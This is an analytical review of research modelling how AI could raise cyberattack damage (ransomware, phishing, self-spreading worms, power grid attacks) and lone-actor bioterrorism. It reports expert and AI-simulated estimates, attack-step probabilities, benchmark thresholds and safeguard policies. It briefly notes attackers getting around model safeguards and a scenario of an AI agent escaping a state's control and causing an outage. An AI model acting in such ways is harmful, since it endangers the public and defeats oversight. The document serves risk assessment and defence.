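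For the probability of success, the researchers assumed that the attackers always manage to find a vulnerable company and obtain the tools they need. Nine steps remain:

| Step | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important systems and data | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
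| Gathering the files | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the infected machines | 90% |
| Copying the files out | 85% |
| Encrypting the company's data | 80% |

No step is less likely to succeed than a coin toss, but the product of all nine is only 6.4%.

The last factor is damage. About 30% of victims pay, and the researchers put the average payment at $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack when victims who refuse are included. Repairs and lost business cost another $650,000. The total is about $0.8 million, most of which never reaches the criminals. The baseline is therefore:

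10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This corresponds to 128 successful attacks. The total would be about $10 million with one group instead of ten, and about $410 million with 40.

As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom income of these groups to an estimated 3,000 people working as affiliates worldwide. This gave $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransom payments that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted for 2024. However, the estimate of 3,000 people comes from the same rough assumptions as the ten groups, so the totals could agree by luck.

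### From test scores to estimates

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers needed key risk indicators, measurable quantities from which they could infer each factor. They considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair more than 40 real software flaws, taken from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. Many of the rejected benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to mark the answers.

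The researchers then asked experts to suppose that criminals have full use of a model, and that a certain task is the hardest one it can reliably solve. How likely are the criminals to get into the company's network? The experts repeated this for harder tasks and for the other factors. The small-company ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates.

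The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in this Delphi study, and nine accepted. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value fell within that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters and then revised them.

The discussion showed that many obstacles for criminals have little to do with hacking. Some experts thought AI would bring in new groups, but others pointed out that affiliates need a reputation and the LockBit ransomware operation used to require a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about ransom negotiations. AI might help criminals write more persuasively in a foreign language, but many companies have a fixed policy on paying or hire professional negotiators.

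Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI hinders the attackers, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. One of the experts who reviewed the baselines did better in a small test. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to this reviewer, who objected to all three.

Human experts gave estimates for only the small-company ransomware scenario, because the process takes weeks. For the other eight, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

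The researchers also had to decide which task represented the best models of late 2025. This was difficult because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best system they knew of was OpenAI's o3 model working in the coding tool Codex. It had found five flaws, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually missed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. The researchers call the procedure imperfect.

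Finally, they combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from a curve fitted to that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time keeps together answers that belong together, since an optimist about one step may be an optimist about the next. For quantities such as the number of groups, the curve has an average of

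μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the number of ransomware groups is between one and 40 and most likely ten, the average is 13.5. This is why simulated averages can be well above the result of multiplying the most likely values, as in the $102 million baseline.

### What the models show

With AI at the level of late 2025, the expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, where, according to the simulated experts, AI already helps attackers research victims and write personalised emails. The estimates were generally higher still with a model that solves every benchmark task.

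In the small-company ransomware scenario, the uplift comes from many small changes. According to the simulated experts, AI at the late 2025 level raises the most likely number of groups from 10 to 12 and the attempts per group from 200 to 215. The probability of getting into the network rises from 60% to 66%, and the probability of running malicious code from 50% to 61%. None of the simulated experts' estimates for groups, attempts or attack steps changes by more than a quarter, but multiplied together, the changes roughly double the number of successful attacks. The uncertainty is much larger than this effect. The middle 90% of simulated results for annual damage runs from $9 million to $1.75 billion.

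Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers give two reasons. First, the simulated experts thought that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is plausible, but an elite team could stop using a tool that didn't help, and the simulated experts acknowledged that such a team could limit the problem. Second, the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the method, so it is poor evidence that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

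None of the four factors explains most of the uplift across the scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the main factor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would attract the police. The results don't show that AI consistently helps weak attackers more than strong ones. Ransomware groups showed no clear sign of moving to larger companies, and the results for infrastructure were mixed.

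For small-company ransomware, the only scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model, even though the researchers had told them that it could do everything the weaker one could.

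Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, because there is no record of attacks to check the answers against. Even the result for seven of the nine scenarios depends mostly on one AI model's estimates of how useful AI is to criminals. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the figures can help set priorities. This is reasonable if the simulated experts make similar errors in every scenario, which is hard to confirm when humans have assessed only one.

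The results also depend on their date, because models keep improving. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55% by October 2025. The baseline is supposed to describe a world where AI can't solve even the easiest of the chosen tasks, but models passed that level before the baseline data ends. Some of the "baseline" attackers may therefore already have had AI help, which would make the uplift look too small. Stronger models have come out since October 2025, so the estimates for late 2025 no longer describe the best tools available, and the estimates for solved benchmarks deserve more attention.

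### Google DeepMind's search for the costliest steps

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind began by analysing more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's files on security breaches. The attempts included looking up published software flaws, writing more persuasive fraudulent emails and inventing company profiles. A recorded attempt doesn't mean that the AI was useful or that an attack succeeded.

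The DeepMind researchers selected seven types of attack from this material, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They compare the selection to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. Economists track the basket's price from year to year, and the researchers want to track the cost of carrying out these attacks as AI improves.

The modellers look for bottlenecks, the steps that take attackers the most time, money or skill. According to Murray and colleagues, a step counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's resources. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, including 60 to find a flaw and five to write an email. An AI model that halves the time needed to find the flaw saves 30 days, while one that halves the time needed to write the email saves only two and a half. The modellers aim to test AI models on the bottlenecks and use the results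 to decide which defences to strengthen.

The DeepMind researchers ran their own test with 50 challenges that the company Pattern Labs had kept private, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI models of early 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not yet give them breakthrough abilities.

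Measuring costs has an advantage when AI makes an attack cheaper but no more likely to succeed, as Heiding and colleagues found when they compared automated phishing with the work of human experts. The SaferAI models reflect such savings only indirectly, if experts expect them to lead to more attackers or more attempts. Murray and colleagues reply that a probability is always clearly defined, while a cost combines time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one another. They also expect probabilities to work better for other dangers, such as biological weapons, and consider the two approaches complementary.

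The two groups also look at different parts of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI had significant potential in three areas that most tests neglect: gathering information about a target, avoiding detection, and keeping access to a network over time. In SaferAI's small-company ransomware scenario, information gathering always succeeds, and avoiding detection and keeping access are not separate steps. The SaferAI researchers didn't make long-term access a step because an attack can succeed without it. They didn't make detection one because it already affects the other steps, and they wanted to avoid counting it twice. An expert estimating the chance that an attacker can run malicious code therefore has to remember that AI may also have helped to hide the code.

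### Past attacks as a guide to future ones

The most serious objection to SaferAI's selection is that it favours attacks that have already happened. Removing unrealistic combinations makes sense for a world without AI, but AI might make some of them realistic. For example, the filter removes an amateur attack on a power grid because amateurs lack the skill, which AI could provide.

The formula also has trouble with such cases. If no amateurs attack power grids today, the baseline is zero, and no percentage increase can describe the change. An analyst would have to guess how many amateurs will try once they can. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge this and say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

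DeepMind's records don't solve the problem, because they cover only what people have tried with the AI available at the time. The records of AI use also come largely from known hacking groups that used Google's Gemini models. In addition, Rodriguez and colleagues chose their attacks partly by how common they already were.

Murray and colleagues admit that their scenarios are biased towards familiar attacks. Experts had suggested stranger scenarios, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. They reply that they were looking only 12 months ahead, and that new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the total risk over that time. They also say they included a few new elements for variety.

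This is a fair defence of a one-year forecast, but that year ends in December 2026. The defence is also stronger for the number of attacks than for the damage they cause. As an invented example, an attack that has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost $50 billion adds $500 million to the expected annual loss, about five times the ransomware baseline. The SaferAI models are weak on such cases because they use experts' estimates of average damage and don't model rare disasters separately. Murray and colleagues say this probably leads to underestimates, and recommend separate models for extreme losses.

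Other simplifications push the estimates up. The SaferAI models assume that attackers can get around every safeguard in an AI model and that defenders don't improve their methods. The researchers defend both assumptions for the near future, arguing that people still break the safeguards of the best models and that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster than defenders do. A company can't yet use these models to estimate how much its safeguards reduce the risk, though the researchers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets full access.

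The nine results also can't be added up to give the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because the scenarios leave out many attacks and some scenarios overlap. For example, the access broker in scenario 3 sells passwords to ransomware groups, and the estimate for that scenario includes damage from the resulting ransomware attacks.

### Hacking puzzles as a measure of persuasion

The second main objection is that neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive a person, even though phishing is the scenario with the largest uplift at the late 2025 level. The researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. They admit that neither benchmark suits this step.

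A good score in one area can still be evidence of ability in another. The researchers asked the experts to imagine what else a model could do if it solved a given task. Inferring one ability from another was reasonable for older models, because those better at programming were usually better at writing too. But some experts in the workshop pointed out that companies now train models heavily on technical problems, so a model may become much better at hacking without becoming a better negotiator.

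The researchers agree that controlled trials would be better evidence, but they used benchmarks because trials are expensive, cover only existing models, and are sometimes impossible. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers steal secrets from a weapons company. That is a good reason to use benchmarks for espionage, but a weaker one for phishing, where trials have been done. Heiding, who ran one of those trials, also co-wrote the SaferAI study. The trial's click rates could help to estimate the first step of the phishing scenario directly, leaving benchmarks for the steps that nobody can test.

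Researchers can also check some of the predictions against real attacks. Murray and colleagues say that one of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, double-extortion attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice. If no such rise appears, that ransomware model is probably wrong. The cause of a rise would be harder to establish, because AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

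## Two large-scale cyber scenarios: self-spreading worms and a power grid attack

SaferAI's models use average damage and give little information about rare disasters. Murray and colleagues recommended separate models for those. In July 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, published two reports that fill part of this gap. One is about worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without the attacker having to break into each one. The other is about a cyberattack on the American power grid.

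The worst computer worms of the past relied on rare and powerful exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software). *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines how much the expected economic damage from worms would rise if AI let many more people develop such exploits. Its model covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large number of computers. It excludes worms for spying or sabotaging machinery, as well as effects on health and politics.

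### WannaCry and NotPetya

Worms were once common. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer has listed the cyberattacks since 1998 that hit many companies and, according to at least one public source, caused more than $800 million in damage. The list includes 17 worms, 15 of them from before 2009. Individual hackers seem to have released many of the early ones, sometimes to show off. One person created ILOVEYOU with about two weeks of work, and it infected some 50 million computers in 2000. Then software companies introduced better email filters and automatic updates, and major worms became rare.

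Halstead and Righetti don't trust the damage figures on this list. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the SoBig worm's damage ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. They accept the list as evidence that many people with modest skills were willing to release worms, and that such people can no longer do so.

The only two major worms since 2009 appeared within three months of an unusual leak. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed an exploit called EternalBlue and secretly used it for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it some time before 2017 and published it on 14 April 2017. On 12 May, North Korea's WannaCry worm used it to spread, encrypting files and demanding ransoms. On 27 June, Russia used it in NotPetya, a worm aimed at Ukraine that also spread to foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company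 Maersk. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many users hadn't installed it.

The damage is hard to establish even for these two attacks. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti found only one study that explains its method. It adds $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies to a $7.3 billion fall in revenue further down their supply chains. The study leaves out Ukrainian companies, although about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. It may also count sales as lost when they went to rivals or were only delayed. A cruder calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the study and estimate the damage at about $10 billion.

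Scaling up WannaCry's costs to English hospitals gives a low-confidence estimate of about $1 billion for its total cost. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would have been about $4 billion.

Both worms could have done far more harm. WannaCry had a kill switch that stopped it from encrypting files if a certain web address was in use. A security researcher registered the address seven hours into the attack, when the worm had infected about 230,000 computers and the number was doubling every 1.2 hours. At that rate, the worm would have reached all of the about 400 million vulnerable computers in another 13 hours, assuming none had the fix. If damage had grown in proportion to infections, it would have come to $3.9 trillion.

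Halstead and Righetti reject this figure because a worm slows down as it runs out of new computers, defenders disconnect their networks, and a company that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. They prefer a set of scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's of London published in 2019, in which a worm infects tens of millions of computers and causes between $85 billion and $193 billion in damage. Security has improved since then, so they estimate that a worm today could cause at most about $150 billion in damage.

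They are less consistent about the minimum damage. Their review of past damage gives a lower bound of $10 billion, but they use $1 billion when calculating results from other people's estimates. On a logarithmic scale, which suits such a wide range, using the lower figure moves the midpoint from about $39 billion to about $12 billion. Expected damage is proportional to this input, so the choice of lower bound could change the result by a factor of three.

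### Why one kind of exploit is the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti define an "elite exploit" as one that needs no action by the victim, lets an attacker run programs remotely with at least administrator rights, and works on more than ten million systems. They argue that developing one is much harder than everything else involved in making a destructive worm.

Part of the evidence is economic. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue, which implies a cost of roughly $100,000 to $1 million depending on how many people worked on it. Brokers who buy exploits for governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite one. If individual hackers could produce them, there would be so many for sale that the price would collapse. The elite exploits discovered in real attacks since 2020 also came from leading states, spyware companies and one prize-winning researcher. (Halstead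 and Righetti had an AI model search the records for these cases, and they call the result preliminary.)

The timing in 2017 is the most striking evidence, but it has two possible explanations, and elite exploits were scarce under both. North Korea and Russia may have been unable to develop such exploits, or they may have had some and saved them for espionage, because an exploit loses most of its value once an attack reveals it. The leaked exploits were about to become worthless anyway, so the two countries lost nothing by using them in a worm.

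The same episode also counts against the argument. Anyone could download EternalBlue after the leak, and some individual hackers would surely have liked to cause chaos with it. Yet only two states managed a major attack before most users had installed the fix, and North Korea's worm was full of errors. The work that remains after obtaining an exploit must therefore be difficult too. Halstead and Righetti estimate that for WannaCry it took three to 25 months of one person's time. They expect that an AI model able to develop elite exploits would also be good at this work, since both depend on general programming skill. That is likely, but the size of the risk depends on whether it is true.

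Experts who reviewed the report also pointed out that a destructive worm might not need an elite exploit. It might combine weaker ones, for example, or change its own code as it spreads. A developer that tests only for elite exploits could therefore approve a model that makes such a worm possible.

### Capability, willingness and damage

The model sorts attackers into five classes by the most demanding operation they can carry out on RAND's scale, from OC1 to OC5. It treats each state as a single attacker. For each class i, the probability of an attack within a year is

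pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch a destructive worm, and willingness is the probability that at least one member would do so if able. The probability of at least one attack by anybody is then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The expected damage is P multiplied by the damage a worm would cause. The model covers only the first attack, because that attack might lead companies to improve their security or might inspire imitators.

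Halstead and Righetti made their own probability estimates and also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) for theirs. The table shows the median estimates assuming no further progress in AI, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters.

| Class of attacker | Willing to release a worm | Able to develop an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
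|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyist | 99 / 90 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% |
| OC2, professional hacker working alone | 85 / 85 / 99% | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% |
| OC3, experienced group of ten | 4 / 60 / 90% | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% |
| OC4, state such as North Korea | 4 / 57 / 18% | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% |
| OC5, leading state | 3 / 35 / 5% | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% |

The people most willing to release a worm are the least able to, so a tool that gave them the ability would matter a lot. But the authors, superforecasters and experts disagree widely about everyone else. With these medians, the formula gives a yearly chance of a destructive worm of about 4%, 26% and 38% respectively. The two such attacks between 2009 and 2025 correspond to about 13% a year.

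Much of the gap comes from how willing each group is to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti give low figures for organised criminals because a worm attracts too much attention. The Ukrainian group behind the Conficker worm of 2008 never used it for a major attack because it had spread so far that security specialists around the world were watching it. States risk retaliation and may hurt themselves, as Russia did when NotPetya reached Russian companies. The experts still thought leading states far more likely than organised criminals to release a worm. They also disagreed about the skill of mid-level attackers. Some gave a state like North Korea a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others gave it more than 50%.

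The formula covers attackers who develop their own exploits but has no term for leaked exploits, although both attacks on which the model is based used them. It can also underestimate the risk from large classes of attackers. The survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 hackers at level OC2. If AI enabled a quarter of them to develop elite exploits, that would be at least 2,500 people. Suppose 20 hackers in the class are willing to release a worm and each has a 25% chance of being able to develop such an exploit. The probability that at least one of them can is over 99%, but entering 25% as the capability of the whole class gives a much lower risk. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

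### What the survey found

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in two waves. The first, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and eight experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, again had 13 superforecasters but only four experts.

Respondents first estimated the risk assuming no further progress in AI. They then imagined that a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best models enable 25% of moderately skilled (OC2) hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They also assumed that anyone could download these models and that the models had no safeguards.

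The median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled in both groups, from about 12% to 41% among experts and from about 5% to 15% among superforecasters. The median expert's estimate of expected damage from all destructive worms that year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible because past worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average. Very unlikely catastrophes may explain part of the difference. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and a 0.1% chance of losing $5 trillion adds $5 billion to the expected total. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, which would add only $0.5 billion. Halstead and Righetti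 rely more on their risk model, in which the AI described in the survey adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year through the first attack alone.

The tripling is easier to believe than the sums of money, since someone who overestimates every probability may still judge the ratio correctly. But it isn't independent support for the idea that exploits are the bottleneck, because respondents had read a 16-page version of the report, without its estimates, before they answered. Some had also commented on drafts, and the researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach. Unlike the experts in SaferAI's Delphi study, the respondents had no chance to discuss and revise their answers. The second wave had four experts, so one person's opinion can shift the median considerably.

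The survey also asked when AI would reach the level in the hypothetical study. The median answers were 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters in the report's summary, but 2032 and 2030 in a later chapter. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They find it hard to rule out that a model this capable would already meet the study's condition if anyone could download it without safeguards.

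### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

Respondents compared free release without safeguards with two other policies. Under the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and trains it to refuse requests for exploits. Under the second, the public version has the same protections for four months, while four large software companies and three organisations of vetted security researchers use an unrestricted version to find and fix flaws. After the four months, anyone can download the model.

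The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that either policy would lower the risk of a $10 billion worm, but individual estimates of the effect varied widely. Many expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers, since more capable ones could get around the safeguards, or steal the model and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months would give defenders enough time to protect so many systems, and some thought that the later release would undo much of the benefit.

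The best policy depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and this probably changes over time. AI can help attackers develop exploits and defenders write fixes, but users still have to install the fixes. For widely used software, Halstead and Righetti think it takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users to install a fix, and they expect the risk to be higher during this period. Later, defenders may gain the advantage, because software companies can use AI to remove flaws before they release a product. Refusals that also apply to defenders would delay this improvement.

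### A week without power for 100 million people

In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a cyberattack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage, or about $1,000 per person. That is ten thousand times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A blackout one ten-thousandth that size would, for example, leave 280,000 people without power for six hours.

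The cost per person is uncertain. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises an older scenario by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million people lose power and losses reach up to $1 trillion. If the $1 trillion figure were right, a much smaller blackout would cause $100 billion in damage.

Van der Merwe examines two ways attackers could cause the larger blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascade, in which one failure leads to the next, and then keep the power from coming back. The main limit on both is operational capacity rather than any single narrow technical skill. Attackers would have to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens or even hundreds of targets.

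Attacking many targets is harder than attacking one, even when each attack is likely to work. Suppose attackers need to succeed at 50 sites and have a 90% chance at each, independently of the others. They would succeed at all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. They could allow for failures by preparing more attacks than they need. In the Lloyd's scenario, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), only 10% of the targeted generators had to go down to cause a widespread blackout. But every extra target takes more people, time and planning, which already limit the attackers. An AI model that improved one skill would make little difference, but one that could organise the entire operation might help them a great deal.

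Specialists disagree about how realistic a power grid attack is. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) calls a large attack extremely difficult and draws on the experience of hurricanes to question the fear that a blackout would lead to riots. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior American energy official, says that the grid offers more points of attack as it expands, though it has so far avoided a large-scale breach. *Securing the Grid* (Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar) traces much of the disagreement to inconsistencies in how researchers model threats to the grid.

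### Who would attack a grid

Leading states may already be capable of a $100 billion attack, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them. Van der Merwe expects the fear of retaliation or escalation to deter them except in an active conflict. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, makes the same point in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), warning that the United States would not necessarily respond "only in cyberspace". *The Big One* also notes that hackers linked to the Chinese government have already got into American infrastructure.

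Conflict can remove this restraint, especially when the victim can do little to strike back. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) describes a blackout during an American military operation in January 2026 and attributes it to manipulation of the grid's control systems. This is one account of one case, but it suggests that a state's willingness to attack differs greatly between peace and war, which a single yearly figure doesn't show.

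An attack could also happen by accident. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state with access to the systems behind food and water supplies could lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage. The experts Axios interviewed tended to consider accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack. A model that multiplies capability by willingness leaves out such accidents because they don't require anyone to be willing to attack.

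Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI model that enabled unskilled people to coordinate attacks on hundreds of targets would probably also create more serious dangers elsewhere, so developers who waited for this warning would act too late.

A threshold of $10 billion may be more useful, since van der Merwe considers an attack of that size qualitatively easier. At $1,000 per person, $10 billion in damage would mean a week without power for ten million people, though costs may not fall in exact proportion to the size of the blackout. States may also be more willing to cause a smaller blackout. In the infrastructure scenarios of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the attackers want to do serious economic damage without provoking full-scale retaliation.

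### A warning sign for worms but not for blackouts

Based on the worm analysis, researchers could test a model by giving moderately skilled hackers access to it for three months and counting how many develop an elite exploit. The grid scenario has no comparable test. A model's score at finding software flaws, for instance, is weak evidence of whether it could help someone run a long operation against hundreds of targets.

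A three-month trial is slow, however, when developers release new models every few months. They could use quicker tests in which the model works alone or with specialists, but would then have to guess how well less skilled people could use it. Even with a warning sign, someone must still decide how much risk is too much. Halstead and Righetti note that a Californian law on AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in harm. The damage from another NotPetya would be well over the first threshold but far short of the second.

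Halstead and Righetti chose the worm scenario partly because it has a clear bottleneck. Developers have a similar reason to concentrate on dangers they can test for. That is a sensible way to start, but the lack of a convenient test doesn't make a blackout less likely. To assess the risk of a grid attack, developers would need to watch for broader signs, such as how well models can plan and manage long operations with many parts.

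### The uncertain cost of ordinary cybercrime

AI could do as much economic damage as a single worm or blackout by making common crimes slightly more frequent or more profitable. Judging such an increase requires knowing what cybercrime already costs. In GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (March 2026), Kamile Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti reviewed 27 estimates of the worldwide cost, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Some came from security companies, which have a commercial interest in making the problem look large.

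The three researchers built their own estimate from surveys of victims, which include crimes not reported to the police. They scaled up an American survey of individuals to get about $200 billion a year in direct losses worldwide, and a British government survey of businesses to get another $200 billion in losses and response costs. Extra spending on defence adds about $100 billion. The total is $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, and the researchers assumed they could infer losses in other countries from the size of their economies.

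If cybercrime costs $500 billion in total, a 20% rise would add $100 billion, enough to reach the level at which some AI companies promise extra safeguards. Criminals could cause this rise by using familiar methods more efficiently. But if the true total is $1 trillion, a 10% rise is enough, and if it is $100 billion, cybercrime would have to double. The percentage rise in cybercrime that a developer should tolerate under a dollar threshold can therefore vary widely, depending on the true total.

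Nobody could observe a 20% rise directly either, because victims underreport, definitions change and no single source covers all losses. AI may also reduce total losses by improving defences, which would hide some of the harm it does. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti suggest also looking for indirect signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the number of people fraud operations employ.

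## The bioterrorism scenario: an epidemic started by a lone attacker

GovAI's worm model multiplies attackers' ability by their willingness. Seven months earlier, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) had applied the same idea to biological weapons. Righetti wanted to convert capability test results into expected deaths for one narrow scenario.

In this scenario, one to five people deliberately release a virus they made themselves, starting an epidemic. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The attackers take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. Ted Kaczynski, who sent mail bombs in the United States for 17 years, would qualify as this type of attacker. The definition would exclude the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

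Righetti chose contagious viruses because other biological attacks killed only nine people between 1970 and 2019. Lone attackers are the least capable today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The model leaves out state programmes, larger groups, agents that don't spread from person to person, and laboratory accidents, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI at a given level. It is a lower bound only if the estimate for lone attackers isn't too high.

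### Three barriers and the tests for them

Such an attack is currently very difficult because the attacker has to identify a virus that could cause an epidemic, have the laboratory skill to make it, and plan an operation that lasts months without anyone noticing. Experts Righetti interviewed compared these three barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes and removing one matters more if the others are weak.

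For each barrier, Righetti defines a result that would show AI had lowered it substantially. "STEM graduates" are people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Barrier | Result that would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Discovery | A team of experts produces a design, and most judges on a panel chosen by the American national security community think it would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19 |
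| Laboratory skill | In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a specified known virus within three months by ten percentage points |
| Operational planning | In a randomised trial, AI enables STEM graduates to write an attack plan within two weeks that a similar panel scores at 7 out of 9 on average |

For comparison, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 out of 9 for their plans in a 2023 study by RAND.

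The laboratory trial would have 100 participants, all with internet access. One group would use the newest models, without refusals, and the other would use models from about 2023, so the trial would measure how much more the newer models help. It would be small for its purpose. With 50 people in each group, a gain of ten percentage points is five extra successes. If five people succeeded in total and the newer models made no difference, all five would still be in the same group about 6% of the time. Righetti also requires that a second team be able to replicate the result, which would make a fluke much less likely.

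All the AI estimates in the report describe the risk if a model crosses the thresholds and nobody adds safeguards. They don't predict whether or when that will happen.

### Six factors

The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a certain education and enough money to try. L is the share who could make the virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also succeed outside one. R is the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year. E is the probability that a released virus causes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. Where two values appear below, the second applies once AI has crossed the laboratory and planning thresholds.

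| Factor | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million deaths, with or without this AI help.

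The number of people is the best-documented factor. Righetti started with American degree statistics, gave less weight to older graduates whose skills may be out of date, removed people who couldn't afford the equipment, and multiplied by about 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gave roughly 100,000 biologists, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources. Reviewers questioned some details, such as whether an attacker could take out a loan, but these matter little compared with the uncertainty in the other factors.

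### Laboratory skill and persistence

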